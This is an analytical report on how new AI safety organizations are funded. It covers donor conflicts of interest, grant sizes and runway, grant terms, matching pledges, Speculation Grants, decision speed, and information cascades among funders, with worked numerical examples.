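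An Anthropic employee who has put shares in a donor-advised fund (DAF) can have the fund sell them and spread the money across other investments. This is sensible anyway, because the employee can then promise a two-year grant without watching the stock price. The money in the DAF also stops depending directly on Anthropic's share price, although an ordinary index fund still contains a lot of AI stock. But selling doesn't change the employee's stake in the shares they have kept, or their loyalty to colleagues.

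Donors can go further by giving away their whole stake. Moskovitz and Tuna did this with their Anthropic shares, but the nonprofit that received them is undisclosed, so outsiders can't check whether it funds groups that assess Anthropic. Coefficient's newer policy of giving its company shares to a malaria charity is easier to trust because the recipient is public and has no role in AI.

The easiest safeguard is for a new organization to publish the names of its large donors, where they work, and what share of its budget comes from each AI company's staff. Readers can then decide how much to trust a report that praises Claude. Anonymous grants from donor-advised funds make this difficult, so the organization would have to ask large donors to identify themselves and turn down those who won't. But disclosure can't reveal a study that the staff quietly decided not to do.

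How strict a founder should be about these donations depends on the organization's work. A training program or a biosecurity group can probably accept them and publish the donors' names. An organization that tests AI companies has good reason to refuse gifts from those companies' staff, or at least to keep them to a small part of its budget. If it accepts one, it should ask for the whole grant before anyone knows the test results.

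## Size, duration and terms of a first grant

The grant sizes that funders publish for new organizations range from $20,000 to more than $200 million. Whether a founder can get the whole grant at the start depends on how the funder pays, and the benefit of getting it all then depends on how long the money lasts. The figures below come from the funders, except Halcyon's, which comes from Manifund.

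| Funder or program | Published size | Published period |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Seed Grants | $20,000 to $200,000 | 6 to 12 months |
| TAIF | Typically below $150,000 | None |
| Falcon Fund (animal welfare and AI) | $25,000 to $150,000 | None |
| Halcyon Futures, nonprofit seed grants | Up to $3M | None |
| Tailwind, pre-seed | $200,000 to $2M | 9 to 18 months |
| Tailwind, seed | $2M to $20M | 18 to 36 months |
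| Tailwind, scale | $20M to more than $200M | None |

TAIF is unlikely to keep increasing its grants as the organizations it seeds grow. EA Funds expects grants above $300,000 to be rare and doesn't plan to make any above about $1 million for the foreseeable future. It would rather leave established organizations to larger funders.

BlueDot's maximum grant is the same size as Tailwind's minimum. In principle, a founder could test an idea with a Seed Grant, build a team with pre-seed money and launch with seed money. But no funder promises a grant for the next stage, and Tailwind doesn't require applicants to have received a Seed Grant.

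### What new organizations actually get

Published ranges are a poor guide to the typical grant, and public databases don't mark which grants were an organization's first. BlueDot's 19 Seed Grants average about $79,000, well below the middle of its published range. BlueDot doesn't list the individual amounts, so outsiders can't calculate the median.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) lists individual amounts. In its 2025 round, 82 of the 88 recipients had a Speculation Grant, a quick early payment with a median of $40,000. The median total recommendation was $240,500. Many of the recipients were years old, so neither figure is a median for first grants. RAND, for example, got a Speculation Grant of $490,000, while the accelerator Seldon Labs got $20,000.

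The sizes of a few individual first grants are known. Timaeus started with $143,200 from four regrantors, ChinaTalk's first outside funding was about $38,000, and BlueDot gave Exona £50,000. All three organizations later raised more money, so their first grants probably aren't typical. Resolution's $160 million is far larger than any of these.

### How long the money lasts

Suppose three people start a research group. Each earns $150,000, which is modest for an experienced machine learning researcher. Benefits and payroll taxes add 25%, and the group works under a fiscal sponsor that keeps 8% of the group's funding.

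| Item | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Three salaries | $450,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes | $112,500 |
| Compute, travel and office | $87,500 |
| Costs before the sponsor's fee | $650,000 |
| Sponsor's fee | about $57,000 |
| Total to raise | about $707,000 |

Because the fee applies to the total, the founders have to divide by 0.92 instead of adding 8% to their costs:

$650,000 ÷ 0.92 ≈ $707,000

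They spend about $1,940 a day, weekends included. The next table shows how long different grants would last.

| Grant | Amount | Runway for the three-person team |
|---|---|---|
| A "first $25k grant", EA Funds' example | $25,000 | 13 days |
| Median SFF Speculation Grant, 2025 | $40,000 | 3 weeks |
| Average BlueDot Seed Grant | $79,000 | 6 weeks |
| TAIF's usual maximum | $150,000 | 2.5 months |
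| Median SFF recommendation, 2025 | $240,500 | 4 months |
| Largest Tailwind pre-seed grant | $2M | 34 months |
| Largest Halcyon seed grant | $3M | 51 months |

Manifund's *Find funding, fast* lists even smaller grants, such as Leo Gao's $10,000 microgrants, each enough to fund this team for its first five days.

Small funds clearly don't expect to pay for a team like this. A single founder with a salary of $80,000 and other expenses of $10,000 needs about $120,000 a year once benefits and the sponsor's fee are included. The average Seed Grant would last this founder eight months, within the 6 to 12 months that BlueDot has in mind. Real requests are often closer to the single founder's budget. Lyra Research, one of the organizations in Catalyze Impact's first program, asked for $100,000 for six months, less than a third of what the three-person team would spend.

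A small first grant pays for one founder, or one full-time and one half-time founder, to find out whether to build a team. Founders run into trouble when they use it to hire the team immediately.

Tailwind expects its money to be spent much faster, in 9 to 18 months. At that rate, a $2 million grant would cover $111,000 to $222,000 a month, two to four times what the example team spends. The extra money is presumably partly for growth and partly for higher pay. Coefficient Giving tells founders that it wants budgets with salaries that can compete for top talent, and that a founder who hesitates because of pay should get in touch anyway. If the example team's three people earned $300,000 each and other costs stayed the same, $2 million would last 18 months instead of 34.

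### What comes with the money

Unlike a restricted grant, a general support grant can pay for anything within the organization's charitable purpose. For example, a founder building a scorecard of AI companies might learn in the second month that someone else is about to publish a good one. A founder with general support could switch to more useful work immediately, but one with a restricted grant would have to ask the funder first and might feel pressure to finish a redundant scorecard.

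New organizations often change their plans, so general support is more useful to them than to a university lab with a settled research program. It is also common; all 88 of SFF's 2025 recommendations were for general support, though many were restricted to one project inside a larger host organization. The AI Safety Camp, for example, can spend its money as it chooses, but its host can't spend that money on other projects.

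Tailwind's pre-seed money usually comes as a research or planning grant for the broad purpose of developing an idea, building a team and checking that the approach works. Individuals can get it before they set up a legal entity. For seed funding, they need an entity or a fiscal sponsor, or have to be ready to arrange one quickly.

Funders can pay a grant all at once or in installments. BlueDot pays its Rapid Grants as a lump sum after any required checks, which makes sense for a few thousand dollars. For larger grants, installments let a funder keep the unpaid portion if the team breaks up. But if a $200,000 grant arrives in two halves, the founder can't safely offer anyone a year's contract until the second half comes.

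Some installments depend on milestones. About a third of Resolution's grant, for instance, depends on its hiring and its need for computing power. BlueDot offers up to $200,000 to Incubator Week pairs whose pitch it backs and, according to Manifund, pays "within two weeks of good progress".

A good milestone is something the founders can control and an outsider can check, such as hiring an engineer or signing up a first partner. "Show that the method works" is a bad milestone for a research group because the method may not work, and the founders would then lose their funding for finding out what the grant was meant to test.

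Reporting requirements tend to be light. Astral Codex Ten's *Apply for an ACX Grant 2025* (2025) told applicants that winners might have to fill in a 15-to-30-minute form "every few years". Wang Wei, whose organization Marcus Abramovitch has funded, praised him on the Falcon Fund's Manifund page for giving unrestricted money without requiring "reporting theater".

Grantees have good reason to praise their funders in public, but the complaint about reports that nobody uses is easy to believe. Funders can also ask for too little reporting. If a funder hears from a grantee only once every few years, neither the funder nor anyone else will learn much from a failed project. For a small grant, a half-hour call and an honest one-page report at the end seem about right.

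Founders can apply to Coefficient for a renewal or a larger grant whenever they are ready, including during a seed grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes past grantees submit a new application and warns them that different people with different opinions will probably read it.

If a funder decides not to renew, it can make an exit grant, a last payment that gives the organization time to find other money or close in an orderly way. Open Philanthropy's database includes one of $55,000 to Animal Nepal, an animal welfare charity. The same amount would fund the three-person AI team for four weeks, which is enough time to give staff some notice but not to find another major funder. Founders can reasonably ask about exit grants before accepting a first grant, when the question is less awkward than it will be later.

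### Matching pledges

A matching pledge is a funder's promise to add to whatever an organization raises elsewhere, up to a limit. SFF introduced these as an option for applicants in its 2025 round. That year, 29 of the 88 recommendations included one, and pledges made up more than a quarter of the total.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process* explains the rules with an imaginary Beta Institute. Beta asks for the first $35,000 as an ordinary grant. After that, it wants SFF's funder to give $2 for every $1 Beta raises, on up to $50,000 of outside donations, so the largest pledge it could get is $100,000.

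If the evaluators recommend $20,000, Beta gets $20,000. If they recommend $100,000, it gets the $35,000 grant and a $65,000 pledge, and has to raise $32,500 to claim the whole pledge. The table shows what Beta would end up with if it raises all its outside money in one quarter.

| Beta raises | SFF's funder adds | Beta's total, including the $35,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $35,000 |
| $4,000 | $0 | $39,000 |
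| $10,000 | $20,000 | $65,000 |
| $32,500 | $65,000 | $132,500 |
| $50,000 | $65,000 | $150,000 |

Beta gets no match on $4,000 because SFF doesn't make matching payments of less than $10,000 for a quarter. An organization that hears "we recommend $100,000" may end up with barely a third of that.

Applicants accept this risk because doing so makes a recommendation more likely. SFF's software first calculates every grant without the match. It then estimates how much more good each applicant's funding would do when the outside money brought in by the pledge is included. If Beta's funding is worth 100 points without the outside money and 130 with it, the software multiplies every evaluator's curve for Beta by 1.3 and recalculates all the grants.

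Applicants choose their own matching rate. To claim a $100,000 pledge, an applicant would have to raise $25,000 if SFF's funder gives $4 for each dollar raised, $100,000 at $1, or $400,000 at 25 cents. The software gives a bigger boost to applicants who set harder targets. Founders have to guess how much they can raise before they know whether they'll get anything.

Some of that boost rewards money that would have come anyway. A gift counts as long as it arrives between SFF's announcement of the pledge and the deadline, even if the donor promised it before the announcement or never heard about the pledge. This generous rule is good for grantees, but it means the software may overestimate how much money the pledge brings in.

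The rule about who counts as an outside donor is much stricter. The money can't come, directly or indirectly, from any funder of the round. In 2025 the rule excluded Tallinn. In 2026 Moskovitz was also a funder of the Main Round, so a literal reading would exclude Coefficient's grants as well. A new organization would then have to raise its matching funds without the two donors most likely to support it.

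Matching pledges suit organizations that already have donors. MIRI, which has been raising money for many years, received a recommendation of $1.6 million in 2025, of which almost $1.4 million was a pledge. Timaeus's recommendation included $70,000 from a Speculation Grant, and the remaining $206,000 depended on matching. A founder who has never raised money should probably request an ordinary grant large enough to survive on and treat the pledge as a bonus. The pledge also isn't legally binding, so it would be a poor basis for a job offer.

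### Several small grants or one long one

The main argument for starting small is that the funder can stop funding a team that turns out not to be good. Suppose that one new team in five is good, that running any team properly costs $1 million, and that a $100,000 pilot, which counts towards the $1 million, shows whether a team is good. A funder with $10 million can pay for ten teams in full or start with pilots and continue only with the good teams.

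| | Pay in full | Pilot first |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per team | $1,000,000 | $280,000 |
| Teams tried | 10 | about 36 |
| Good teams fully funded | 2 | about 7 |

The $280,000 is the cost of the pilot plus a one-in-five chance of paying the other $900,000. Pilots don't have to be very accurate for this to work. Even if half of the good teams looked bad in their pilots, the funder would still end up with about five good teams instead of two.

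But the calculation assumes that 36 teams exist. If the funder can find only ten, it gets two good ones with or without pilots, and the pilots only save money. Assessing 36 teams before and after a pilot would also take about 70 decisions instead of ten. Pilots therefore suit a small fund like TAIF better than Coefficient, which is limited more by staff time than by money.

It also assumes that the pilot will produce useful evidence. Coefficient Giving warns founders that they will have to make progress with "limited feedback loops", since a nonprofit has no rising revenue to show that its work is useful, and prevented catastrophes are hard to measure. Six months is long enough to see whether two founders get along, hire sensibly and finish things, but it is usually too short to tell whether a research agenda will make AI safer.

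The known cases fit this fairly well. The regrants to Timaeus and Rob Long paid for short trials, which were better at showing that the people were worth backing than at settling any research question. But Manifund chose both as examples of success, so they don't show how often starting small works.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) comes closest to testing this at scale, because its Speculation Grants act as a first stage. SFF subtracts the early grant from the amount recommended in the later round (*SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, 2025). If that amount is less than the organization has already received, the organization keeps the difference.

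In 2025, later evaluators thought seven of the 82 recipients should get less than they had already received in early grants. The Mathematical Metaphysics Institute, for instance, had received $235,000, and the evaluators thought it should get $85,000. The list of recipients leaves out organizations that got an early grant and then no recommendation at all, so it doesn't show how often the evaluators disagreed with the early grantmakers or how good the early grantmakers' record was.

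SFF's second look also doesn't quite provide the kind of learning the argument depends on. The person who made the early grant may know the founders well by the time of the round, but other people make the funding decision. Coefficient's grant investigators are better placed to use what a first stage reveals.

The main argument for long grants is that they help attract good people. A researcher with a secure job at an AI company has little reason to join a group with four months of funding, however good its plan. EA Funds makes a similar point about founders. If a short grant puts off the best candidates, the funder sees only how the project does with its second choice of staff, and may wrongly conclude that the idea was bad.

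Coefficient's willingness to pay competitive salaries suggests that it takes this problem seriously. Its view that talent is the field's tightest constraint also supports longer grants, since it implies that losing a good hire is worse than wasting some money. But this is a funder's judgement from experience, and Coefficient hasn't published figures on whether grantees with longer funding hire better people.

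Saving founders time on fundraising is a weaker argument for longer grants than it first appears. Suppose an application takes a founder 20 hours, and it takes five applications to get one grant. A founder on six-month grants would spend 200 hours a year raising money, about a tenth of a full-time job, while a founder on two-year grants would spend 50. Saving 150 hours a year is useful, but it wouldn't justify committing an extra million dollars to an untested team.

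Worrying about fundraising probably harms founders' work more than the hours it takes. Wang Wei, commenting on the Falcon Fund, said that people do their best work when they aren't constantly thinking about how to pay the bills. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimates that a full round takes six to eight months, so a founder with a six-month grant who wants SFF money next has to apply before doing any of the work.

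Long grants also offer some protection if AI companies' share prices collapse and donors have less to give, but only if the organization already has the money. A donor whose fortune has just fallen by 80% may not pay the remaining installments of a three-year grant. One of the people Chen consulted suggested that a crash might not matter so much, because AI safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled. Even if that is true for the field, a founder would still have salaries to pay.

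None of these funders appears to have published a comparison of organizations that started with short grants and those that started with long ones. A simple comparison could easily mislead, because funders give the longest grants to the founders they already trust most. The best test would be to randomly give applicants who barely qualify either six or 18 months of funding, then check three years later who is still working and on what. A fund that makes dozens of similar grants a year could try this.

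For now, Tailwind's design looks like a sensible compromise. Its first stage is a test, but it lasts at least nine months, pays people properly and lets a successful team ask for more money after three months. A founder negotiating with any other funder could ask for similar terms, with enough money to finish the test and keep paying everyone while the next funder decides.

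## How quickly funders decide

A founder may have to wait for a funding round to open, for the funder to decide, and then for legal checks and payment. Funders mostly advertise the decision time, but either of the other waits can be longer.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) stopped taking applications for its 2026 Main Round on April 22 and published its recommendations on September 30, just over five months later. It expected to pay those grants by the end of the year, so somebody who applied on the last day could wait eight months for the money. Somebody who applied a day later has to wait for the next round. If that round has the same dates, they will get a decision about 17 months after applying, although they can get a Speculation Grant in the meantime.

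Manifund collected most of the times below, as of November 1, 2026.

| Source of money | Time to a decision | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Manifund regrants | Days | Stated |
| BlueDot Rapid Grants | 5 days | Average |
| Falcon Fund | About a week | Stated |
| Coefficient, Jacob Tsimerman's institute | 12 days from first conversation | One case |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | 21 days to first feedback | Target |
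| BlueDot Seed Grants | About 4 weeks | Stated |
| SFF Speculation Grants | A few weeks to a month for most applicants | Stated |
| Coefficient, Resolution | 6 weeks from first conversation | One case |
| TAIF | 6 to 8 weeks, currently longer | Stated |
| Lightcone Commons, first round | 2 months after the deadline | Planned |
| Coefficient's capacity-building call | Up to 3 months | Stated |
| SFF Main Round | 5 months after the deadline | Actual, 2026 |

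These figures don't all measure the same thing. GTR's first feedback may be an invitation to a call, before any decision. Coefficient's 12 days are counted from a conversation that an unknown founder might need months to get. Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, one of the highest prizes in mathematics, so Coefficient's staff did not first have to find out who he was.

Decisions can also come later than planned. Schmidt Sciences planned to decide on two of its 2026 calls in the summer but had announced no winners by November 1. TAIF warns applicants that it is responding more slowly than usual. Lightcone Commons expected recommendations around October 23 and had published no results by November 1, although the forecasting company Manifold Markets announced that day that it had won $275,000. SFF met its September target with one day to spare, but its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, admitted that confusion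 about the process had delayed some decisions. Founders should probably treat a funder's stated timeline as the best case.

Lightcone Commons now plans to close its second round in mid-December instead of January, and aims to run a round every month after that. Habryka expects monthly rounds to cut the average decision time to two or three weeks.

### From a yes to the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund typically gets money to a charity about 20 business days after approving a grant, but vetting by the charity that runs the donor-advised fund can add one to three months. Companies wait one to three months because SFF also does background checks on them. Coefficient's medians in 2024 ranged from 22 to 40 days. Lightcone Commons expects most grantees to have their money within a month.

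These differences can matter more than the speed of the decision. Suppose one founder starts a company and gets approval from SFF in a week, then waits three months for the background checks. Another waits four weeks for a funder's decision and gets the money a week later. The second founder can hire someone about two months before the first. Founders can avoid some of this delay by having a fiscal sponsor ready and by asking early on who will send the money and what that organization requires.

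### Fast Grants and Lightspeed Grants

Much of the enthusiasm for quick grants dates from the COVID-19 pandemic. In the spring of 2020, leading virologists were waiting to hear whether they could spend their existing grants on the virus. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, typically takes 200 to 600 days to decide on an application. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, came up with an alternative in a five-minute call, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Quick Grants From Tech Billionaires Aim to Speed Up Science Research* (2023).

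They launched Fast Grants about ten days later. Its founders describe how it worked in a16z's *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021). Scientists could fill in the form in under half an hour, and the first winners heard within 48 hours. Later rounds took up to two weeks. The program raised more than $50 million and made over 260 grants from more than 6,000 applications.

Twenty reviewers, mostly early in their careers, spent perhaps 20 to 40 hours each on the program. That is 400 to 800 hours in total, or about four to eight minutes per application. At least three reviewers read each winning application, but only one or two of them had to be enthusiastic.

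Fast Grants could judge each applicant in four minutes because it accepted only scientists who ran their own labs or research programs and were already working on COVID-19. Universities had already hired these scientists and checked their credentials. A new AI safety organization often has no such record, so a funder that copied Fast Grants' promise to decide within 48 hours would be taking a bigger risk.

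In a survey of Fast Grants recipients, 64% said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said it had sped their work up by a few months. The founders, however, suspect that most recipients would have found money eventually, and their best guess is that the program brought some important work forward by perhaps six months. The founders' view seems closer to the truth, since gratitude can bias recipients in their funder's favor.

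Quick funding did not always lead to quick research. Fast Grants paid for several trials of existing drugs, but very few took place, typically because university ethics boards and similar bodies were slow to approve them. An AI safety founder may face a similar delay if the grant arrives in a week but a visa takes six months.

Quick grants existed before Fast Grants. The US National Science Foundation has had a rapid grant program since 1990, which saves time by skipping review by outside experts and now caps grants at $200,000. But Fast Grants was very influential in Silicon Valley, and Manifund traces its emphasis on speed partly to programs like it.

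In 2023 Habryka's Lightcone Infrastructure tried something similar with Lightspeed Grants, a program for projects meant to improve humanity's long-term future. The application form was supposed to take one or two hours, and Lightcone promised an answer within 60 days. Applicants who needed money urgently could ask for an answer within 14 days. Habryka later said the team had met these deadlines or missed them only slightly.

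SFF (2023) puts the total at $9.62 million, in grants from $1,000 to $493,000. One $30,000 grant was for Catalyze Impact, which later ran the incubation program that included TamperSec and Luthien. Lightspeed received more money after its first decisions, so it reversed some rejections.

Someone has to pay the people who make quick decisions. Lightspeed has not run another round. Habryka said the round took around eight months of staff time, plus $20,000 for each of five evaluators. He said repeating it would need about $500,000 a year for running costs. That is about 5% of what the round gave away, the same percentage as the fee Lightcone Commons now charges its donors.

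### Speculation Grants

Lightspeed could promise quick answers partly because it borrowed people from SFF's Speculation Grants program. The program has about 40 "Speculators", who each have $400,000 to $500,000 to give away. Each can approve a grant alone within a week of an application, though SFF expects them to tell the other Speculators. Most recipients get the money within a month of approval.

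SFF once held its rounds twice a year, according to *SFF Speculation Grants as an expedited funding source*, its first announcement of the program on the EA Forum. Its Main Round is now annual, so founders need Speculation Grants more than before. The form is the only part of the process SFF has not made quicker, because evaluators will later use it to judge both the project and the Speculator's decision.

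The Survival and Flourishing Fund refills Speculators' budgets based on how favorably the next round's evaluators view their grants. In its hypothetical example, a Speculator called Alice starts with $200,000 and grants $50,000 to the Beta Institute, leaving her with $150,000.

In the next round, the evaluators score the $50,000 against the most valuable dollar granted in that round, which counts as $1. Suppose they decide that Beta's $50,000 did as much good as $33,000 of those best dollars. Tallinn then chooses how much to put back into the program as a whole. If that is three times the combined score of all the quick grants, Alice's budget grows by 3 × $33,000, or $99,000:

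$200,000 − $50,000 + $99,000 = $249,000

If the evaluators had thought the grant worthless, Alice's budget would have stayed at $150,000. At this refill rate, a Speculator breaks even if the evaluators value a grant at a third of its cost. When Tallinn contributes less, Speculators need to make better grants to maintain their budgets. Speculators who are also evaluators that year can't score their own grants.

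Alice never receives any of this money personally. The reward is more influence, which goes to people who are good at predicting what the next evaluators will like. The evaluators change every year, and the Speculators choose without knowing who they will be. SFF says Alice is free to fund things the evaluators probably won't value, but if she does it often, she will run out of budget.

Speculation Grants are also how applicants enter SFF's main round, which makes the program less useful as emergency funding. Speculators have until two weeks after the round's deadline to choose, so they can wait to see who else applies. SFF's organizers said in reply to *SFF is very suboptimal* that Speculators had approved more than $8 million in April and May 2026, the two months around the April deadline. That is about 40% of the program's usual combined budget. SFF accepts requests all year but tells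 applicants that their chances are generally best when a round is open. A founder who runs out of money in November may find that few Speculators are reviewing requests.

The ticket also has to keep the round manageable, but Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) that evaluators still had more than 200 applications to deal with after the Speculators had made their choices. Mowshowitz, who has been an SFF evaluator four times, likes the process overall but thought it was clearly breaking down under that load.

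Founders can't easily tell whom to persuade. By February 2025, 18 of the roughly 40 Speculators had let SFF publish their names, and six of those had listed an email address. Applicants have to wait for the rest to contact them.

### Lightcone Commons' direct grants

Habryka helped design Speculation Grants, and Lightcone Commons has a simpler version. A donor gives a "direct grantor" a budget to spend immediately. If the grantor pays a project $10,000 now, the first $10,000 awarded to that project in the next round goes back into the grantor's budget. The table shows three possible results.

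| Next round awards | Grantor gets back | Project gets after the round | Project's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| $4,000 | $4,000 | $0 | $10,000 |
| $0 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 |

The project never has to return anything, so the grantor bears the risk of a disappointing funding round. A founder with a strong application and one month of money left is an ideal candidate, because the grantor can pay the next salaries and be fairly sure of recovering the money.

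A strange idea is harder to fund this way. By default, a grantor who backs one gets back only the $10,000 if they are right and loses all of it if they are wrong. At SFF, a successful bet can leave the Speculator with more than before. Similarly, Habryka encourages donors to give bigger budgets to grantors whose grants turn out very well and to partly repay those whose projects narrowly miss out. How adventurous grantors become will depend on whether donors do this.

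Donors can also decide how much checking to require before the money goes out, from reviewing each grant themselves to adding no extra step. Habryka planned only a limited number of direct grants in the first round. The long-term aim is for most successful applicants to get at least part of their money within one or two weeks of applying.

### The price of waiting

Suppose three founders have left jobs that paid $150,000 a year, and wait seven months for funding, the middle of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's estimate for a full round:

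3 × $150,000 × 7/12 = $262,500

That is more than SFF's median recommendation in 2025, which was $240,500. Shorter waits are much cheaper.

| Wait | Salaries the three founders lose |
|---|---|
| 12 days | $14,800 |
| 4 weeks | $34,500 |
| 8 weeks | $69,000 |
| 5 months | $187,500 |
| 7 months | $262,500 |

The founders lose this money, so it never appears in a funder's accounts. Few people can afford such a loss, so a slow funder will tend to get founders with savings or a rich partner. Most others will keep their jobs until the funder decides. They will still earn their salaries, but the field loses 21 months of full-time work, and one of the three founders may accept a promotion in the meantime and never start.

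Plans also go out of date. *SFF is very suboptimal* points out that facts change in the five months between SFF's deadline and its decisions, and that many projects can't start or grow without funding for at least a year. Evaluators who approve an April plan in September may be funding work the founders no longer want to do. This is especially likely in AI, where a new model can make a research tool obsolete in that time.

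Coefficient is hurrying because it thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years. If so, a seven-month delay uses up much of the time in which the work could help. The founders in the example lose the $262,500 even if transformative AI arrives later.

### What haste costs

Funders save time by asking fewer questions and consulting fewer people. Coefficient now usually needs only one active sign-off besides the investigator's, and an SFF Speculator needs none. But a second reader sometimes notices that a budget doesn't add up, or knows why the founder's last project failed. SFF's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* warned that an individual, not a committee, had chosen each of these grants, and that the grants might not fit SFF's long-term vision.

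Quick grants are hard to undo. In October 2026, SFF withdrew a recommendation, three days after announcing it, because it objected to public statements by the recipient. SFF could cancel the rest of the money, but it had already paid the Speculation Grant.

Funders who must decide quickly tend to prefer people they have heard of. The founders of Fast Grants expected to help scientists at less famous universities, and their scoring gave no credit for prestige, but a large share of the grants went to the top twenty institutions, including Stanford and MIT. The founders were surprised that many scientists at these institutions needed the money. But the reviewers came from top universities and labs themselves, and may have found it easiest to recognize good work by people like their colleagues.

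Hurried funders also turn down good ideas that they can't examine closely, as Astral Codex Ten did. This is probably the more common problem for founders, since a busy grantmaker who is unsure can always say no.

SFF gives feedback only to groups it recommends for funding, so an applicant it rejects after five months learns no more about what was wrong than one whom a regrantor ignores for a week. Explaining a rejection in a few sentences would take an evaluator minutes, but doing so for hundreds of applications would be real work.

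### Do quick grants turn out worse?

SFF's records allow a rough comparison between its Speculation Grants and the amounts its evaluators later recommended. For the second half of 2023, SFF published 12 such grants, totaling $3.7 million. The evaluators recommended at least as much as the Speculator had already given in five cases and less in the other seven. One of the five was Apollo Research, then a new organization, for which the evaluators recommended the same $490,000 it had already received.

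A later recommendation below the early grant doesn't necessarily mean the Speculator made a mistake, because the evaluators took account of money from elsewhere. They recommended nothing for Orthogonal, a research group that had received a $275,000 Speculation Grant, but Lightspeed recommended $493,000 for it that year. When recommendations from Lightspeed and the Future of Life Institute, another donor in that round, are included, only four of the 12 groups have totals below their early grants. The largest gap was for the training program MATS, which got $885,000 early and about $346,000 in later recommendations. MATS is now one of the best-known ways into AI safety research, so the Speculator may well have been right. Far fewer early grants exceeded the later recommendation in the 2025 round, seven out of 82.

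The 2023 list, like the 2025 one, may leave out early grants that no later evaluator supported. Both lists also compare one opinion with another formed a few months later. SFF generally doesn't track what grantees do with their money, so its system rewards Speculators for agreeing with later evaluators, whether or not the project achieves anything.

The founders of Fast Grants doubted that more reviewing time would have changed many of their decisions, though they did not recommend that every funder decide within 48 hours. Brian Nosek, who runs the Center for Open Science, welcomed such experiments but told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that efforts to improve science tend to run on good intentions "without good evidence" about whether they work. The same is true of quick grants in AI safety. The evidence so far gives little reason to think they are much worse than slower ones, but it would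 probably not reveal a moderate difference.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the size of the grant. Three founders with annual salaries of $150,000 each lose $37,500 for every month they wait. The median Speculation Grant in 2025 was $40,000, so a month of extra checks on a grant that size would cost the founders almost as much as the funder could lose. The checks would be worthwhile only if they were almost certain to stop a worthless project. The exception is work that could do serious harm, such as research on dangerous pathogens, because the risk depends little on the size of the grant.

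A month's delay still costs three founders $37,500 when the grant is $10 million, but if the extra checks reduce the chance of wasting the money by just one percentage point, they save $100,000 on average. By this arithmetic, large funders should be slower than small ones, and Coefficient Giving's 12-day approval of $10 million for Tsimerman's institute looks hasty. Coefficient could reply that this was only an initial grant, and that few people are better placed than a Fields medalist to draw top mathematicians into AI safety, which is the institute's purpose. The staff might have learned very little from another month of checks on him, though they would learn much more about a founder they had never heard of.

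## What a first grant tells later funders

Few first grants last long enough to free an organization from fundraising, so founders also want to know whether one grant will help them get the next. A grant from a respected funder can serve as evidence of the team's quality, and the money pays for results that later funders can judge for themselves. The first funder may also introduce the founders to other donors, as BlueDot offers to do with Longview and Coefficient. Other donors may match the grant, either under a formal pledge or because their own money achieves more once somebody has covered part of the budget.

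These effects are easy to confuse because each can produce a small grant followed by a larger one. The timing and source of the later money help distinguish them.

| How the grant helps | When later money should come | What should matter little |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies quality | Soon after the announcement, before the team has done much | How the team spends the grant |
| Pays for results | Once the team has something to show | Who gave the grant |
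| Brings introductions | After meetings with people the first funder knows | The size of the grant |
| Attracts matching money | While the match or the funding gap is open | The team's latest results |

An anonymous grant would be a useful test of whether later funders respond to a team's results or to the first funder's reputation, because it can fund the same work without revealing who the funder is.

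### How much an approval should count

Imagine 1,000 new teams, of which 200 are good. A funder approves 70% of the good teams and 20% of the bad ones, which makes 140 good teams and 160 bad ones. An outsider who knows only that a team has this funder's approval should therefore put its chance of being good at 140 in 300:

(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 47%

If a second funder with the same accuracy then assesses the 300 approved teams independently, it approves 98 good ones and 32 bad ones.

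| What outsiders know | Good teams | Bad teams | Chance that a team is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| One approval | 140 | 160 | 47% |
| Two independent approvals | 98 | 32 | 75% |
| One refusal | 60 | 640 | 9% |

A second funder who copies the first adds no information, so the chance stays at 47%. A founder who lists five funders on a website may therefore have convinced only one of them. If the second funder copies half the time and investigates the other half, and outsiders can't tell which, two approvals raise the chance to 55%. Even two careful funders aren't fully independent if they call the same reference.

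Approval from a picky funder should count for more. Suppose a team has a 20% chance of being good, and a funder approves 40% of good teams and only 5% of bad ones. Its approval raises that chance to 67%. Its refusal lowers the chance only to 14%, because it turns down most good teams too.

A refusal can hurt a team only if outsiders know that it applied. If half of all teams apply and outsiders can't tell which, a team without a grant has a 15% chance of being good, compared with 9% for a team they know was refused. Founders therefore have some reason to prefer funders that keep applications private, although a public proposal can attract donors they wouldn't otherwise meet.

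### Information cascades

Copying becomes a bigger problem when funders decide one after another. Suppose each funder funds any team with at least a 40% chance of being good. Each knows what earlier funders decided but not why, and its own opinion is as accurate as the first funder's in the example above.

| Earlier decisions | Chance if the funder likes the team | Chance if it doesn't | What the funder does |
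|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 9% | Follows its own opinion |
| One approval | 75% | 25% | Follows its own opinion |
| Two approvals | 91% | 53% | Approves either way |
| One refusal | 25% | 3% | Refuses either way |

After two approvals, the third funder approves even a team it dislikes. The fourth funder therefore learns nothing new from that approval and does the same. After one refusal, every later funder who knows about it refuses, whatever it thinks of the team. Economists call this an informational cascade. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch give the example of a paper that one journal has rejected. A referee at the next journal who hears of the rejection is more likely to reject the paper too, and a third referee who knows of both rejections is even more likely to.

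In the funding example, 30% of good teams get no grants because the first funder misjudges them. If five funders decided independently, 99.8% of good teams would get at least one grant, but so would 67% of bad teams, compared with 20% under the cascade. Copying saves donors money on bad teams but leaves many good ones unfunded. That is a bad tradeoff for funders who expect a few big successes to make up for the rest of their grants.

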